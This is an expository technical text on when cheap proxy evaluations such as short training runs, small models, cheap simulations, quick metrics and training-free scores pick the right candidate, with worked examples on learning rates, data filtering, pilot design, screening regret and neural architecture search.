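Some reversals come from poor tuning rather than a real difference between the candidates. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models under many randomly chosen settings. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 settings per size, the usual smooth fall in loss with size did not appear, and they needed 256 settings to measure it accurately. A small run with default settings therefore partly measures how well those defaults suit each candidate. Repeating the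 run with new random seeds does not remove this error. Wang and colleagues found that it can also reverse a ranking of datasets.

### Short-horizon bias

The curves for different training settings can also cross. One such setting is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, use a simple mathematical model to show why judging learning rates after a few steps favours rates that are too small.

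Their model is a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In each direction, let h be the steepness, and let A be the expected squared distance from the bottom of the bowl. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum, is hA/2 per direction. At each step the training algorithm sees the bottom in a slightly wrong place, with an error of variance σ². With a learning rate α and no momentum, one step changes A to

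(1 − αh)²·A + α²h²σ².

The first term is progress towards the bottom, and the second is the noise the step adds. In a steep direction even a small learning rate makes fast progress, so a large one mainly adds noise. In a shallow direction the noise is tiny, and a small learning rate makes hardly any progress.

Suppose there are two directions, one with h = 1 and A = 1, and the other with h = 0.01 and A = 100. Each starts with an excess loss of 0.5, and σ² is 1 in both. The table compares learning rates of 1 and 0.1. In the last two rows, the run that started at 1 drops to 0.1 for its final 20 steps.

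| Training | Excess loss, starting at 1 | Excess loss, 0.1 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 200 steps | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 200 steps, then 20 at 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 10 steps, then 20 at 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

After 10 steps the small rate is clearly ahead, because the large one keeps the steep direction noisy. The small rate still leads after 200 steps, so a comparison made before the rate is lowered would choose it. But by then the large rate has almost converged in the shallow direction. Lowering the rate removes most of the noise within 20 steps, and the run that started at the large rate of 1 ends with about one eighth of the other's excess loss.

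Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with momentum, 1,000 directions and 250 steps. At each step, a greedy schedule used the settings that gave the lowest loss one step later, and it ended with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings they found reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. That schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

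They found the same bias in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They tuned how quickly the learning rate fell, judging by the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. The differences in classification error were much smaller, though the network with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

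The bias disappears in their model if there is no noise, or if all directions are equally steep. The first exception holds only if the chooser can reset the learning rate and momentum at every step. With less freedom, the ranking can reverse even without noise. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) studies warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. In the paper's noise-free model, a high peak rate makes each step overshoot in the steepest directions, so the error there shrinks slowly. The lower rates during warmup remove that error faster but slow progress in the shallow directions, so a longer warmup starts out worse and can end up better. In experiments with small language models, the best runs spent between 23% and 39% of training on warmup, and some runs with a longer warmup overtook those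 with a shorter one only after both warmups had ended.

The direction of the bias depends on how someone shortens the run. The last row of the table shows that a run of 30 steps ranks the two learning rates correctly if it includes the final drop. But complete short runs favour rates that are too large for the full run. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained language models on different numbers of tokens (pieces of words), and each run completed its own planned reduction in learning rate. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best peak rate was 0.00154 for 25 billion tokens and 0.00061 for 100 billion.

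*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls this fall a robust finding, though researchers disagree about its size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of training length, while Bjorck and colleagues' formula for larger models is close to one over the cube root. For a run eight times as long, the first rule divides the rate by 2.8 and the second by about 2.

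Stopping a long run early and completing a short one are therefore different ways to evaluate a candidate with little compute. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that models taken from partway through a long run score substantially worse than models from shorter runs with schedules tuned for that length.

### Scarcity that appears only at full scale

A small training run needs so little data that it can use the best data alone, but a large run has to repeat the best data or add worse data. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied this with CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. It compared training on 128 million picture-caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10% of those pairs that a popular filter rates highest.

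After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, training had used each filtered pair about 10 times, and the filtered data led the unfiltered data by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered data did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair more than 30 times, but each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

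The same reversal occurs with the strictness of the filter. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but at 640 million the order was reversed.

Goyal and colleagues explain this with a model in which a pair's usefulness halves every τ repetitions, where τ is a fixed half-life. If a good pair is at first three times as useful as an ordinary one, it becomes less useful than an unseen ordinary pair after about 1.6τ repetitions. A short run on the same collection ends before this happens, so it systematically overrates strict filters.

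One remedy is to shrink the collection along with the run, so that the small model repeats its data as often as the large one will. But the best number of repetitions can be lower for larger models. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, 80% of the training text came from a fixed collection of 100 million tokens. On a mathematical collection, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats, a large difference in loss, with half as much training. On medical and legal text, training a 520-million-parameter model with the number of passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.85 and 2.49 nats respectively.

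Other studies of language models also find that large runs need looser filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered collection goes from worst to best as computation increases, provided the model and the number of training steps are both large enough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share of data to keep grows with computation C, as C^0.25 for one collection and C^0.14 for another. With ten times the computation, the best share would be about 1.8 times as large for the first collection and 1.4 times as large for the second.

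The point at which a strict filter stops helping depends on the filter and the training settings as well as on the amount of computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tests a different filter and finds no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), up to ten passes over a strictly filtered collection beat one pass over a collection ten times as large, if the researchers adjust weight decay, a setting that limits the size of a model's parameters.

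### Floors and ceilings

A cheap evaluation can also give similar scores to candidates that differ a great deal. If a small model has learned nothing that helps it on a four-choice test, it scores about 25% whichever dataset it trained on. In the equation, b is then close to zero, so noise and small systematic errors determine the ranking.

Suppose two datasets would give large models scores 10 points apart, but the small models differ by only half a point on a test of 1,000 questions. At 25% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the better dataset scores higher only about 60% of the time. More questions would help, but not if the small models are only guessing.

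Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of language-model tasks improve predictably with scale. They add that choosing the metric carefully can reduce this irregularity but not remove it.

A ceiling on the cheap test's scores is especially harmful when choosing a winner, because it hides differences only among the best candidates. Suppose six candidates have full scores of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the cheap test is accurate up to 80 but cannot go higher, so it gives 50, 60, 70, 80, 80 and 80. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.93, but the cheap test cannot distinguish the top three candidates. Picking one of them at random gives an expected regret of 10 points.

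### Leaving out part of the goal

Suppose the full score is f = u + v and the cheap evaluation, g, measures only u. Its systematic error is then g − f = −v, so it favours candidates that score poorly on v. Flynn's genetic-circuit simulator, which ignores the load on the cell, is an example.

Language-model developers often use loss on unseen text as a stand-in for task performance. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their losses are equal. That may be true in general but not exact enough to pick a winner. *ArchSpace* (2026) varied the learning rate and batch size of a billion-parameter model. Every run finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the best task score. With runs this close, noise in the task score could also explain the mismatch.

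### Telling noise from systematic error

Two checks help tell these explanations apart, and neither requires a full evaluation. The first is to repeat the cheap evaluation of the leading candidates with new random seeds, which change details such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between two candidates' averages, each over m runs, has a standard error of s√(2/m). A lead that is not much larger than this may be due to noise. The second is to run the cheap evaluation at several sizes and see whether the lead changes.

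| With new seeds | With larger cheap runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps changing | The lead varies without a trend | Noise, or candidates that are nearly tied |
| The leader stays the same | The lead shrinks or reverses | Systematic error that depends on size |
| The leader stays the same | The lead holds steady | No sign of an error that depends on size |
| All scores stay near chance | Differences appear | A floor |

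Wang and Kanamori's results on mathematical text fit the second row. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all 12 pairs of runs with different seeds, so noise cannot explain why 16 won at 50 million. Bjorck and colleagues' results on learning rates also fit that row. For a 350-million-parameter model, changing the seed changed the estimated best rate by about 3%, while increasing the training data from 50 billion to 400 billion tokens cut it by more than half.

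Sometimes the trend is clear enough to predict a reversal. In the example of crossing curves, B leads by 0.47 at C = 9, by 0.30 at C = 16 and by 0.20 at C = 25. These leads fall on a straight line when plotted against 1/√C, and extending the line to C = 400 predicts that A will lead by 0.1. But extrapolating this far multiplies the noise by about 2.3. If each measured lead has a standard error of 0.05, the prediction has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to tell which candidate will win. Repeating the small runs reduces this error, but in practice the shape of the curve is also uncertain.

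A steady lead can still be misleading. If the cheap evaluation leaves out part of the goal, it does so at every size, so neither check will detect the omission. The checks also won't detect a shortage of data that begins only beyond the largest cheap run. Finding these errors requires full evaluations of at least a few candidates.

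## How to test a cheap evaluation before relying on it

To test a cheap evaluation, the chooser can run both it and the full evaluation on a small pilot set of candidates, then check how much worse the cheap evaluation's top candidate does on the full evaluation than the best candidate in the set.

1. Score every candidate cheaply, exactly as in the real choice.
2. Run the full evaluation on the pilot candidates, with the same tuning and conditions that will apply in the real choice.
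3. Sort the pilot by cheap score. Calculate the screening regret for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then the top-k overlap and the rank correlation.
4. Compare the regret with the largest acceptable loss. It is best to set that limit before seeing the results.

Suppose that eight pilot candidates, listed from the highest cheap score to the lowest, have full scores of 71, 74, 70, 79, 66, 68, 60 and 55. Spearman's rho between the cheap and full scores is 0.81. Choosing the candidate with the highest cheap score gives a regret of 8 points, because its full score is 71 and the best is 79. Fully evaluating the top two and choosing the better one reduces the regret to 5 points. Evaluating the third leaves the regret unchanged, and evaluating the fourth finds the best candidate. A correlation cannot show how much each extra full evaluation reduces the regret.

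The value of k from the pilot has to be scaled up for a larger set. If the pilot is a random sample, its top four out of eight correspond to the top half of all the candidates, so a shortlist from 200 candidates would have about 100 names.

### Which candidates to include

A random pilot sample gives a fair estimate of the correlation over the whole set, but it rarely includes the best candidates. In Lee and colleagues' set of 608 porous crystals, two come within 1% of the optimum, and a random sample of 30 has a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

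If a pilot includes only the candidates with the highest cheap scores, range restriction lowers the correlation, so a cheap evaluation that works well on the whole set can look useless. The pilot also misses any good candidate with a low cheap score, so its screening regret can be zero even when the true winner is outside the pilot.

Testing only the top and bottom candidates makes the cheap evaluation look better than it is. In the normal model, the cheap scores in a pilot drawn from the top and bottom tenths have 1.8 times the original spread, which raises a correlation of 0.70 to 0.87.

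A reasonable compromise for 608 candidates is to take the 15 with the highest cheap scores and another 15 at random from the remaining 593. The first 15 show whether the cheap evaluation ranks the top candidates correctly, and the random 15 show whether it gives good candidates low scores. To estimate the correlation over the whole set, the chooser should give each of the random 15 about 40 times the weight of each of the first 15, because each random pick represents about 40 candidates.

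Fifteen random draws will reliably detect a failure only if it is common. Even if none of them beats the best of the leaders, more than 100 of the other 593 candidates could still do so, at the 95% confidence level. If the candidates belong to different families, such as different network architectures, the pilot should include several from each, because a pilot with only one family cannot reveal a systematic error that favours that family.

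### How much a small pilot can show

Correlations from small pilots are imprecise. For a random pilot of n candidates with roughly normal scores, the standard 95% interval runs from tanh(z − 1.96/√(n − 3)) to tanh(z + 1.96/√(n − 3)), where z is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the measured correlation. A measured correlation of 0.9 gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.96 with 20 candidates and 0.85 to 0.93 with 100. When choosing among 100 candidates in the normal model, the interval from the 20-candidate pilot corresponds to a sixfold range in expected regret, from 0.10 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.96 to 0.60 at 0.76.

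Top-k overlap is even coarser, because with k = 5 it can take only six values. It also depends on the number of candidates, so overlap in a pilot is not comparable with overlap on the whole set. A cheap evaluation that ranked candidates at random would average 25% overlap in a pilot of 20 but under 1% on all 608.

A pilot with few candidates also tends to understate regret. In the normal model, the expected regret from choosing the cheap evaluation's top candidate is 1.7 times as large with 1,000 candidates as with 20.

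Reusing the pilot gives a steadier estimate of regret without any new evaluations. In *Finding efficient trade-offs in multi-fidelity response surface modelling*, van Rijn, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) draw many smaller samples from one set of simulations and use the simulations left out of each sample to measure prediction error. A chooser could similarly draw several hundred random subsets of 15 from a pilot of 30 and calculate the regret in each. If regret is zero in most subsets but large in a few, the average depends on one or two candidates that the chooser should look at individually. This does not make up for a badly chosen pilot, because no subset can contain a candidate that the pilot missed.

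### A correlation of 0.998 and a poor shortlist

The porous crystals show how badly a test based on correlation alone can fail. They are covalent organic frameworks, whose pores can separate the gases xenon and krypton. The full score is a framework's selectivity, a ratio that measures how strongly it favours xenon, calculated from a detailed simulation of gas molecules in the pores. The cheap score estimates selectivity using Henry's law, which describes how gases stick to a surface at low pressure, and takes 6.5% as much computation. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.998, and the squared Pearson correlation, R², is 0.98.

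Even so, screening by cheap score left a regret of 4.52, in units of selectivity. Lee and colleagues do not state how many frameworks they fully evaluated in this screen, so a longer shortlist might have reduced the regret.

This can happen even with a rank correlation of 0.998. With 608 candidates, that correlation means a candidate's two ranks typically differ by about 11 places (root mean square). An error of 11 places hardly matters in the middle of the list, but it can push the best candidate off a small shortlist.

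The best learned method's regret of 0.41 is an average over 20 runs. The method uses two small neural networks, one to predict the cheap score from a framework's structure and the other to predict how far the full score differs from that prediction. Its total budget was equivalent to 30 full simulations, while computing cheap scores for all 608 frameworks takes as much computation as 40, so it did not do better by having more cheap scores.

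Learning a correction does not always help. Lee and colleagues tested four methods based on Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a candidate's score from the scores of similar candidates. All four ended with a regret between 4.9 and 6.6, worse than the plain screen. The figure of 0.41 also slightly overstates performance, because it comes from the best of eleven neural-network methods, and Lee and colleagues chose that method using the same results.

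The table compares the screen with the best neural-network method on four tasks. Each row has its own unit, so regrets are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Candidates | R² | Screening regret | Regret of best learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon selectivity of frameworks | 608 | 0.98 | 4.52 | 0.41 |
| Polarizability of molecules | 1,134 | 0.99 | At most 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Efficiency of solar-cell molecules | 240 | 0.02 | 3.90 | 1.89 |
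| Band gap of inorganic compounds | 3,347 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

Polarizability measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. The full scores are laboratory measurements, and the cheap ones come from a quantum-chemical calculation. R² is about the same as for the frameworks, but here the top 1% by cheap score is almost the same as the top 1% by full score, and a learned correction has hardly anything left to improve. Lee and colleagues also report a screening regret about 50 times smaller than for the frameworks, but the two regrets are in different units, so the ratio means little by itself.

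For the solar-cell molecules, the cheap score is almost useless, yet the learned method halves the regret. The method must be learning mainly from the full scores and the molecules' features, so beating the screen does not prove that the cheap data helped.

### Sharp peaks

How well a shortlist works also depends on how many candidates are nearly as good as the best. The frameworks include two such candidates, so 20 random picks would include at least one of them only 6% of the time. Among the inorganic compounds, where the goal is a particular band gap, 3.6% of the 3,347 candidates, or about 120, are within 0.2 electronvolts of the target. Twenty random picks would include at least one of these about half the time.

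These tasks define "nearly as good" differently, but the contrast is still large. A small error in rank can lead to a much worse choice when the objective has a sharp peak, whereas a much worse cheap evaluation may be good enough when many candidates are close to the best. A pilot can help show which case applies. If the best full score in the pilot is far above the next few, the chooser should make the shortlist longer than the average regret suggests.

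### Overall correlation and agreement at the top

A cheap evaluation can rank the whole set well and the best candidates badly, or the reverse. Suppose it puts the worst 90 of 100 candidates in perfect order and the best ten above them in random order. Spearman's rho averages 0.999, but the evaluation's top choice is the best candidate only one time in ten. If it instead puts the best ten in perfect order and the other 90 below them in random order, rho averages only 0.27, but its top choice is always the best candidate.

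Lee and colleagues tested whether this distinction matters by varying the two properties separately. They started with the polarizability data and trained a model to predict the full scores, and its predictions served as an artificial cheap score with realistic errors. They then degraded this score in two ways. One lowered R² across the whole set, and the other moved some of the best molecules down the ranking but left most of the order unchanged. This produced 126 artificial cheap scores, with R² from about 0.1 to 0.9 and top-10 overlap from 0 to 1. They ran each search method ten times on each score.

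The neural-network methods reduced regret faster than the standard Gaussian process in all 126 conditions. Their advantage grew steeply as the top-10 overlap fell, but at a fixed overlap it barely changed with R². The overlap is therefore more useful than R² for deciding whether to replace a simple method with a more elaborate one.

The difference was less impressive by the end of the budget. The neural networks had lower regret than the standard Gaussian process in 81 conditions, and both had zero regret in the other 45. Against the better of two improved Gaussian processes, the typical difference in final regret was close to zero, though the neural networks reached their final regret faster.

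The experiment covers only one set of molecules, and real cheap evaluations may err differently from the artificial ones. It also measures one search method's advantage over another, not the regret of a simple shortlist. The claim that agreement at the top matters more than correlation for a shortlist rests on arithmetic like the example above and on the comparison between the frameworks and polarizability.

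### The 0.9 rule

Engineers often follow a rule that a cheap simulation is worth using if its correlation with the full one is above 0.9. In 2015, Toal, in *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, compared two ways of spending the same simulation budget. One spent it all on full simulations and fitted a kriging model, which is a Gaussian process under an older name. The other replaced some full simulations with a larger number of cheap ones and fitted a combined model of the form

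full score = ρ × cheap score + correction,

where ρ is a scaling factor and the correction is a second Gaussian process. He used four mathematical test functions, each with an adjustable cheap version, and recorded when the combined model was more accurate.

Toal recommends the combined model if four conditions hold:

- r² is above 0.9.
- More than 10% of the budget goes to cheap simulations.
- Less than 80% of the budget goes to cheap simulations.
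- There are somewhat more cheap simulations than full ones.

His threshold applies to the squared correlation, so the correlation itself must be above about 0.95. Van Rijn and colleagues cite the rule as a correlation above 0.9, which is easier to meet because it only requires an r² above 0.81.

More importantly, the rule concerns a model's average accuracy over all possible designs, so it doesn't test whether the design with the best cheap score is a good choice. R² is 0.98 for the organic frameworks, well above the threshold, and the cheap screen still missed the best ones.

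The threshold is not necessary either. Toal describes a compressor rotor design in which two of the three quantities of interest had an r² of about 0.85. The combined model was still much more accurate, and it led to a design with a 2.34% gain in efficiency, compared with 1.79% from full simulations alone. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* describes a more extreme case.

 

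In that 2026 paper, two cheap evaluations have correlations of only 0.64 and 0.42 with the full function, but a new way of combining them has less than half the prediction error of the next best method. This result comes from one artificial function, designed so that the full score has a curved relationship with the cheap scores, which correlation measures poorly.

Correlation is still informative. In Toal's tests, the combined model never did better when r² was below 0.5. *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024) also finds that how much extra cheap data helps depends heavily on correlation, and that combined models do no better than ordinary ones when the correlation is poor.

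A correlation also applies only to the quantity and conditions tested. In an aircraft-wing problem that Toal describes, r² between cheap and full estimates of drag is 0.95 at Mach 0.75 but 0.0001 at Mach 0.2. A pilot study run only at Mach 0.75 would have missed the lack of correlation at the lower speed.

### Local accuracy and misleading test problems

Two cheap evaluations with the same correlation can differ greatly in usefulness. Van Rijn and colleagues fitted combined models to a collection of standard test functions, using up to 50 full evaluations and 125 cheap ones, and repeated each combination 50 times. They measured whether the error fell faster with more cheap data or more full data. Even at correlations of 0.9 and above, extra cheap data helped a great deal for some functions, while for others almost all the improvement came from full data. At correlations up to about 0.8, extra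 cheap data sometimes made the model worse.

A single correlation averages over regions where the cheap evaluation works and regions where it fails. *Bifidelity Surrogate Modelling* (Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2022) measures the correlation locally instead. It takes a neighbourhood around each sampled design, with a radius of 20% of the design space's diagonal, and calculates the squared correlation inside it, giving nearby designs more weight. It then calculates the share of neighbourhoods in which the squared correlation exceeds a threshold.

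They first applied this measure to 208 problems from earlier research. In most of these, the cheap function was about equally good everywhere, because the problem's creators had made it by distorting the full function evenly. On these problems, the overall correlation looks like an excellent guide. A rule based on it alone predicted whether the combined model would do at least as well as one built from full data, and was right 90.9% of the time.

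They then added problems in which the cheap function is wrong only in certain places or only for certain values of the full score. Real instruments and simulations can fail this way, for example when a physical assumption doesn't hold in part of the design space. The table shows how often each decision method was right.

| Way of deciding | Earlier problems | With the new problems |
|---|---|---|
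| Always use the cheap data | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Use whichever choice is usually right | 81.5% | 61.2% |
| Use the overall correlation | 90.9% | 65.3% |
| Use all measures, including local correlation | 90.9% | 77.3% |

On the wider set, using overall correlation to decide whether to use the cheap data was barely better than always making the same choice. Modest accuracy nearly everywhere was more useful than high accuracy on average. The best simple rule was to use the cheap data if the local squared correlation was at least 0.3 in 87.5% of neighbourhoods, or if the typical error was below 8.4% of the range of full scores.

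These percentages depend on which problems the researchers chose to generate, so 38.8% is not an estimate of how often cheap data helps in practice. The researchers also fixed the budget and the cost ratio, and they advise against using their thresholds as general rules. They again measured success by a model's accuracy over the whole space. Choosing a winner depends most on accuracy near the best designs, which a high average local correlation does not guarantee.

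Calculating local correlations this way took 1,000 evaluations of both functions for each design variable, which would be impractical with a real full evaluation. In *Characterising harmful data sources when constructing multi-fidelity surrogate models*, Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024) repeated the analysis using only the data available for fitting the model. Their selector, which decides whether to use the cheap data, relies on nine measures, several of which are local correlations. It made a good choice 80.6% of the time, compared with just over 60% for always using the cheap data or always ignoring it. Helpful cheap data was easier to recognise than harmful data, so they advise using a cheap source only when there is positive evidence that it will help.

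### When the full evaluation is slow and noisy

A pilot is most useful when the full scores are reliable, but companies that run online experiments often lack such scores. They show each of two versions of a website to a random group of customers to learn which earns more in the long run, but long-run profit takes months to measure and varies enormously between customers. They therefore use a proxy, a quicker metric that should move in the same direction as long-run profit. However, validating the proxy requires the slow, noisy measurement it is supposed to replace.

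Companies usually get around this by using past experiments as pilot candidates. An experiment's effect on the quick metric is its cheap score, and its effect on profit is its full score. *The Noise Is the Signal* examines 262 past experiments at one company and 69 quick metrics that the company could use as proxies. The full score covers profit during the experiment and the following four weeks.

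Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is sampling error. Even a perfect proxy would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.32 (√0.104) with the measured effects, if its errors were unrelated to those in profit. A few experiments also have far more influence than the others, so for a typical metric, the 262 experiments carry about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

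Shared errors can instead raise the correlation. Both estimates come from the same customers, so if one group happens to contain more big spenders, its orders and profit will both be higher. The two measures would then be correlated even if none of the website changes had any effect.

To remove this link, *The Noise Is the Signal* splits the customers in each experiment into two random halves, then measures the effect on the quick metric in one half and the effect on profit in the other. The two errors are then independent, so any lasting agreement across experiments must come from real effects. The same precaution matters when testing decisions based on a proxy. When the paper used the same customers to make each decision and to measure its payoff, the apparent benefit of the ordinary correlation method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

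Subtracting an estimate of the shared error is a common alternative, but it can make the choice worse. Suppose metric A has a true covariance with profit of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, while metric B has 0.8 and 0.4. The subtraction reduces A's lead from 0.8 (2.0 against 1.2) to 0.2 (1.0 against 0.8) but leaves the estimates as noisy as before, so identifying A as the better metric with the same reliability takes sixteen times as many experiments.

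In the company's data, metrics with more shared error also tended to track profit better. In simulations based on that data, the uncorrected correlation ordered 82% of pairs of metrics correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. But when the simulations had no shared error, the uncorrected correlation fell to 60%, and most of the corrections beat it. A company therefore has to check its own past experiments before deciding whether to correct the correlation.

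Repeating the full evaluation on the pilot gives a baseline for judging a cheap evaluation. The baseline is the regret from choosing by the second set of full scores, as if they came from a cheap evaluation. If that regret is 3 points, a cheap evaluation with a regret of 4 is close to the best that the pilot can detect. For training runs, the repeat should use a new random seed, because a lucky seed can raise both an early score and the final one.

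### What each measure is good for

| Measure | What it answers | When it misleads | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation or R² | How closely do the two scores follow a straight line? | A few terrible candidates can raise it, and the leaders can be in the wrong order even when it is high | Both scores for a random pilot, or a mixed pilot with weights |
| Rank correlation or decision accuracy | How well does the cheap evaluation order the whole set? | Mistakes among the worst candidates count as much as mistakes among the best | The same |
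| Top-k overlap | Does the cheap shortlist contain the best candidates? | Near-ties lower it at little cost, and chance raises it in a small pilot | Full scores for the cheap leaders and for enough others to find good candidates they missed |
| Screening regret | How far does the best of the shortlist fall short of the true winner? | The pilot may not contain the best candidates, and noisy full scores distort it | The same, plus a realistic value of k |
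| Local correlation | In which parts of the design space does the cheap evaluation work? | A good average can hide a failure around the best designs | Both scores for many designs spread over the space |
| Split-half agreement | Do the scores still agree when they share no sampling error? | It is imprecise when there are few experiments or the full measure is very noisy | Individual-level data that the chooser can divide at random |

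## Short training runs and training-free scores in architecture and hyperparameter search

A neural network's architecture consists of the operations it applies to its input and the connections between them. Its hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate. A search for the best architecture or hyperparameters can involve thousands of candidates, and a candidate's full score is its accuracy after a complete training run. To save computation, researchers either train each candidate briefly or calculate a score from the untrained network.

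Some public benchmarks give the full score of every candidate, so anyone can calculate regret exactly. NAS-Bench-201 is a table of results for small image classifiers. Each classifier repeats a block with six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. The benchmark's creators trained every design for 200 epochs on each of three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 classes).

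### One epoch of training

Training every network in NAS-Bench-201 for one epoch takes 0.5% of the computation needed to train them all fully. Trofimov and colleagues compared the rankings of the networks after one epoch and after longer training. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.17 on CIFAR-10, 0.06 on CIFAR-100 and 0.21 on ImageNet16-120. A tau of 0.06 means that the one-epoch ranking orders 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

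They then improved the short run with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating a fully trained "teacher" network. They penalized the network when its internal responses to a picture differed from the teacher's. Each run takes about 1.5 times as long, but tau rises to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.45, which means the short run orders about 73% of pairs correctly.

To test whether this led to better networks, they ran searches that combined short runs with 12-epoch runs through co-kriging, a statistical model that predicts the longer run's result from the shorter one's. The table shows the accuracy of the network each search found, averaged over 100 searches with the same computing budget.

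| Short runs used in the search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.78% | 71.44% | 45.44% |
| With ordinary loss | 93.97% | 71.83% | 45.41% |
| With distillation | 93.93% | 72.00% | 45.67% |

Distillation changed the selected network's accuracy by −0.04, +0.17 and +0.26 points. These changes are small for such a large improvement in tau, partly because the final choice was based on the 12-epoch runs, which could correct the one-epoch errors. The networks found with distillation were also already in the top 0.5% of the benchmark, so there was little left to gain.

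Trofimov and colleagues combine short and full training runs because they expect the winners to differ, but they do not measure how often this happens. Their one-epoch correlations are low to moderate, so scores that rank the whole benchmark well are a better test of whether a high correlation guarantees the right winner.

### Scoring an untrained network

Synflow is a widely used training-free score. The calculation has four steps:

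1. Give the network random starting weights and replace each weight with its absolute value.
2. Feed in an input in which every number is 1, and add up the outputs to get a total, R.
3. For each weight θ, calculate how fast R changes as θ changes, and multiply the result by θ.
4. Add up these products over all the weights.

In symbols, synflow = Σ θ · ∂R/∂θ.

In a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, where every weight is 0.5, the signal can reach the output along four paths. Each path contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so R is 1. Every path uses one weight from each layer, so the products in each layer add up to R, and the two layers of weights give a synflow of 2. Doubling the number of hidden units doubles the paths and raises synflow to 4. Adding a second hidden layer of two units to the original network raises it to 3.

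This calculation uses no pictures or labels. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured its running time at 67 milliseconds per network. Some other scores use a few pictures. NASWOT, for example, measures how differently the untrained network responds to different pictures.

### How good the top-scoring network is

Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, tested 13 such scores on 28 tasks. Besides rank correlation, they used two measures that consider only the top of the ranking. Precision@K is another name for top-k overlap. For BestRanking@K, let r be a network's rank by accuracy, n its rank by the cheap score and M the number of networks. Then

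BestRanking@K = (smallest r among the networks with n ≤ K) / M.

BestRanking@K scores a shortlist of K networks by the true rank of its best member, divided by the total number of networks. If the best network on a shortlist of 25 ranks 100th out of 10,000, BestRanking@25 is 0.01. Unlike screening regret, it does not measure how much accuracy the chooser loses.

Krishnakumar and colleagues suggest that both measures may suit architecture search better than Spearman's rho, but they found similar trends with all three measures for K = 5, 25 and 100. No score ranked networks well on every task. One of the two best scores overall was the number of arithmetic operations the network performs (FLOPs).

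*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), a review of training-free scores, reports the accuracy of the network that each score ranks first. The table also includes a second benchmark, NATS-Bench, whose 32,768 networks differ only in layer width. The Zen-score measures how strongly small changes to the input affect an untrained network's output.

| Benchmark and pictures | Best network | Synflow's pick | Zen-score's pick | Largest network |
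|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 73.5% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet16-120 | 47.3% | 26.1% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| NATS-Bench, CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| NATS-Bench, ImageNet16-120 | 46.7% | 35.4% | 46.3% | 44.7% |

On NAS-Bench-201, choosing by synflow gives a regret of 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 21 on ImageNet16-120. Trofimov and colleagues quote results in which random search with 12,000 seconds of training reaches 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 44.6% on ImageNet16-120. Synflow's picks are far less accurate on both, while taking the largest network does about as well as random search on CIFAR-100.

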